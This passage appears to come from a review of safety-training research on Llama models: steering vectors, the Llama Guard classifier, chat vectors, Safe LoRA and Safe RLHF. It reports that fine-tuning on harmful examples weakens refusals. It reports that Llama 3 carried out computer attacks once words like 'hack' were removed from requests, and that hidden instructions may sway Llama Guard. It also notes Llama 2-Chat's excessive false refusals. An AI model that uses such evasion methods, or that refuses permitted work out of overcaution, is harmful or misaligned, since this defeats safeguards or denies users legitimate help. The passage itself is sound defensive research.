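SFT took ten minutes on two GPUs, while computing a steering vector took less than five minutes on one. SFT changed most behaviours more than steering did, although the team had not tuned SFT's settings. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, was an exception. The researchers say that SFT failed to generalise from multiple-choice questions to written answers. But the fine-tuned model also gave the sycophantic answer to only 44% of the new multiple-choice questions, so it hadn't learned the behaviour in that format either.

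The refusal vector changed which option the model picked, but at normal strength it had no effect on the written answers. In an example at double strength, the steered model declined to name a favourite planet, and subtracting the vector made it choose Earth. Stronger steering also made the text worse, which limits how strongly the model can be steered. At normal strength, steering had little effect on general ability. The average probability of the correct answer on MMLU questions with two options was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

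Vectors computed from the base model also worked in the chat model, especially in layers 10 to 15. This suggests that Meta's fine-tuning largely preserved the representations of these behaviours. The same may not be true of refusal in other models, since Du and colleagues later found that a base model's refusal direction did not work in its post-trained version.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a further limitation: the method adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose an activation's component along the refusal direction is 1 for one prompt and 4 for another. Adding 2 gives 3 and 6, though the second prompt may not have needed the increase. Lu and colleagues' later method sets a minimum instead. With a minimum of 3, it would give 3 and 4.

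### A classifier built from the base model

A developer can also use a separate model to check what users ask and what the chat model answers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta built for this purpose by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, the smallest size, to keep it cheap to run. The classifier was trained without RLHF, so it is a clearer example of what SFT can do than anything built on Llama 2-Chat.

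The team treated classification as instruction following. Each input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, the required output format, and an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the answer unsafe, with criminal planning as the violated category.

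Inan and colleagues built their training data from the opening messages of the same Anthropic conversations that Bianchi and colleagues used for their safety demonstrations. An internal Llama model wrote answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled them. Inan and colleagues used three-quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompts and answers for training. The categories varied widely in size, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

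A model trained on these labels alone could simply memorise Meta's policy and ignore the list in its input. To prevent this, the team sometimes removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also removed random categories that the example did not violate, and shuffled the category numbers. The model therefore had to use the policy in its input, so a developer can supply a different one later.

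A text's score is the probability that the model's first token is "unsafe", and the developer sets the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts (higher recall) but usually flags more safe ones (lower precision). The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | Meta's prompts | Meta's answers | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
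| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Google's Perspective tool | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test sets is unsurprising, because it had learned from the same labellers and categories. The other two columns are a fairer test. Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's data when its input included a short description of OpenAI's categories, and slightly beat it (0.872) when the input also contained a few examples. It did best of the three on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that none of them had trained on, though it still made many errors, with a score of 0.626.

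The untuned Llama 2 model couldn't do the task in this format because it produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe". When fine-tuned on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it, because learning one safety policy had made it easier to learn another.

Llama Guard can classify harmful text but was not trained to avoid writing it, so Inan and colleagues warn that it may produce unsafe text if someone uses it as a chat model. They also warn that its training data was almost entirely in English, and that instructions hidden in the text it checks might change its classification.

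### Adding the chat model's changes to another model

Because Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Huang and colleagues subtracted the base weights from the chat weights to get what they call a chat vector,

τ = θ_chat − θ_base,

and added it to a Llama 2 model that had since been pretrained on another language:

θ_new = θ_language + τ.

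In a network with only two weights, if the base model has (0.50, −0.20) and the chat model has (0.53, −0.26), the chat vector is (0.03, −0.06). If further pretraining on Chinese moves the base weights to (0.58, −0.21), adding the vector gives (0.61, −0.27), which combines both changes without any more training. This isn't guaranteed to work in a real network, where the effect of one weight depends on many others. It relies on the two sets of changes not interfering much.

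The team pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the chat vector, fine-tuned the model on about 80,000 Chinese demonstrations written by GPT-4, or did both. They also gave Llama 2-Chat the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored helpfulness from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 judged safety on 200 Chinese prompts per category.

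| Model | Helpfulness | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Unsafe, privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Llama 2, SFT | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% |
| Chinese Llama 2, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Chinese Llama 2, SFT and chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat, Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The model with only the chat vector had not been trained on Chinese demonstrations, yet it followed Chinese instructions. It was also much safer than the fine-tuned model in most categories, though it gave more unsafe answers in the physical harm category (5.5% against 1.5%). Adding the vector after SFT also worked better than starting from Llama 2-Chat, presumably because the later training removed some of the chat model's behaviour.

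Adding the vector can also make the model answer in English again. With the full vector, a different Chinese version of the model answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but it also raised the unsafe rate for insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model had also been through Chinese SFT, half the vector kept the answers in Chinese and the unsafe rate at 1.5%. The right amount of the vector therefore depends on the model's other training, and Huang and colleagues had no rule for choosing it.

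Helpfulness improved similarly in a Korean Llama 2 model and in a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, which used Mistral's own chat vector. The method is therefore not specific to Llama 2, but these tests did not measure safety.

### Using the difference to protect refusals

Hsu and colleagues used the same subtraction to limit the damage from later fine-tuning. Their method, Safe LoRA, calculates V = W_chat − W_base for each weight matrix and treats V as showing the direction of safety training. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it checks how well each update ΔW fits that direction. If the fit is poor, it replaces the update with its projection:

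ΔW ← CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

In the two-weight example, V is (0.03, −0.06). Suppose fine-tuning on a new task adds (0.05, 0.01). The projection keeps only the part of this update that lies along V, which is 0.2 × V, or (0.006, −0.012). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.26. One of the team's experiments used a threshold of 0.35, so the projection would replace this update, but an update with a similarity above 0.35 would be left unchanged.

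To save time, the researchers also used C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Unlike a true projection, this also rescales the result. In the example, it gives about (0.0004, −0.0008), which nearly removes the update. How much real updates shrink depends on V, but this shrinking could explain some of the results. After training Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the team applied the method to every LoRA layer. The average harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, fell from 4.66 to 1.055, and a general helpfulness score rose from 4.54 to 6.34. Before this training, the model had scored 1.058 and 6.31. Safe LoRA may therefore have just undone the training, which is a good outcome when all the data is harmful but doesn't show that the method can keep useful changes while discarding harmful ones.

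A second experiment is better evidence. The team mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries and applied the method to only 11% of the layers. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary score stayed near 50%, up from 34% before fine-tuning. But adding ten of Bianchi and colleagues' safety demonstrations to the training data worked about as well. Harmfulness was 1.32, and the summary score was the same.

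Safe LoRA scored much better than safety demonstrations after training on Alpaca, which contains no deliberately harmful data. Harmfulness was 2.25 without protection, 2.04 with safety demonstrations and 1.09 with Safe LoRA. But the researchers had again added only ten demonstrations, this time to about 50,000 Alpaca examples. A developer would use far more, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. Safe LoRA's clearer advantage is that it needs no safety data, only the two sets of weights.

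### Safety training after instruction tuning

Researchers at Peking University also studied safety training on Llama models, but their first experiments used the original LLaMA rather than Llama 2. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from their own copy of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B. They wanted an assistant that could give both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, so that annotators could compare them. The three resulting models are called Beaver, and PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* also lists LLaMA and Alpaca as the starting point.

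Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. From their judgements the team trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. The aim is to

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The training turns this into a single score, R − λC, and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. When answers are too harmful on average, λ rises. When the model is comfortably within the limit, λ falls.

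Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.2 they score 1.8 and 1.2, so training favours the harmful answer. With λ = 1 they score 1 and 2, so it favours the harmless one. Meta's rule for Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, switched between its two reward models at a fixed threshold. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, and none balanced the two aims as well as the changing λ.

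After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human ratings, the final model scored 364 Elo points above the starting model for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means it would be expected to win about 89% and 80% of pairwise comparisons. Some of the test prompts came from the same red teaming that had supplied training prompts, so the model may do less well against new attacks.

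Having annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately also helped. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate judgements.

Dai and colleagues expected Llama 2 to be a better starting point. PKU-Alignment, the team's research group, released a Llama 2 version of its Alpaca model in May 2024, and the *Alpaca (reprod. / Llama 3) Model Card* describes another made from the Llama 3 8B base model. Ji and colleagues then applied safety training to all three generations. They used the Alpaca models instead of the official chat models because this kind of RLHF mixes in some of the earlier training data to prevent forgetting, and Alpaca's data is public. The table shows how often the trained models beat the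 models they started from.

| Base model | Helpfulness, separate judgements | Harmlessness, separate judgements | Helpfulness, one overall judgement | Harmlessness, one overall judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 87.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87.4% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

Safe RLHF worked about equally well with all three base models, and separate judgements always did better, though only very slightly for harmlessness on the first LLaMA. This is a useful check because the SFT data stayed the same while the base model changed. But the results come from one research group, which compared each model only with its own starting point, so they don't show which finished model was safest.

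The limit in Safe RLHF applies only to an average, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the trained model is not guaranteed to meet it. Later work has focused on such guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two versions of the method converge without a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model used during training to stay within the limits, including those used only to collect feedback. SafeDPO, a simpler alternative, adds the safety labels to DPO. According to *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026), it trains more stably than Safe RLHF and produces safer models.

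### What carries over to other models

Results on Llama 2-Chat can't isolate the effect of SFT. The chat vector, for instance, is a sum of two changes:

θ_chat − θ_base = (θ_SFT − θ_base) + (θ_chat − θ_SFT).

The first bracket is the effect of SFT and the second is the effect of RLHF. Meta released θ_base and θ_chat but not θ_SFT, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. Meta also didn't publish its preference data, so Huang and colleagues couldn't fairly compare their method with RLHF in Chinese. Llama Guard and the models from Ji and colleagues avoid both problems because they start from base models, and Ji and colleagues also use public data.

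Llama 2-Chat was also unusually cautious, as its false refusals on XSTest showed, and results that depend on this caution may not hold for other models. Hsu and colleagues found clear differences even between Meta's own models. When they fine-tuned on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, the share of harmful instructions answered without a refusal phrase rose to 45% for Llama 2-Chat but only 21% for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share to 87% for Llama 2-Chat, but by only about 3 percentage points for Llama 3. Safe LoRA also had to change about 35% of Llama 3's layers, compared with 11% for Llama 2-Chat.

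The basic finding from Llama 2-Chat, that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, carries over to newer models, but the size of the effect varies a great deal from model to model. The small effect on Llama 3 depended on the learning rate, and a higher rate weakened its refusals but also made it less useful. In Cao and colleagues' much larger 2026 study, fine-tuning on Alpaca clearly weakened refusals in seven of eight newer chat models.

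Remedies have transferred to newer models less reliably. Xiao and colleagues found in 2025 that limiting changes to the first tokens still protected newer models, but leaving the safety prompt out of training, which had worked well for Llama 2-Chat, failed for Qwen2.5. Steering has transferred better. Lu and colleagues steered Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 models in 2026, though other recent work suggests that refusal involves more directions than the early experiments implied.

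In these studies, researchers now mostly use Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma models in place of Llama 2. The OLMo models are a better replacement for questions about SFT, because their developers publish the training data and the model versions between training stages. This let Zhao and colleagues study SFT without preference training.

Newer models also act through software tools, which most of the Llama 2 experiments didn't test. Halloran reports that Llama 3 models refused to attack a computer when the request contained words such as "hack" or "backdoor", but carried out the same attacks when those words were removed. After Halloran trained five popular open models with DPO and SafeDPO to refuse such disguised requests, none refused more than 47% of them.
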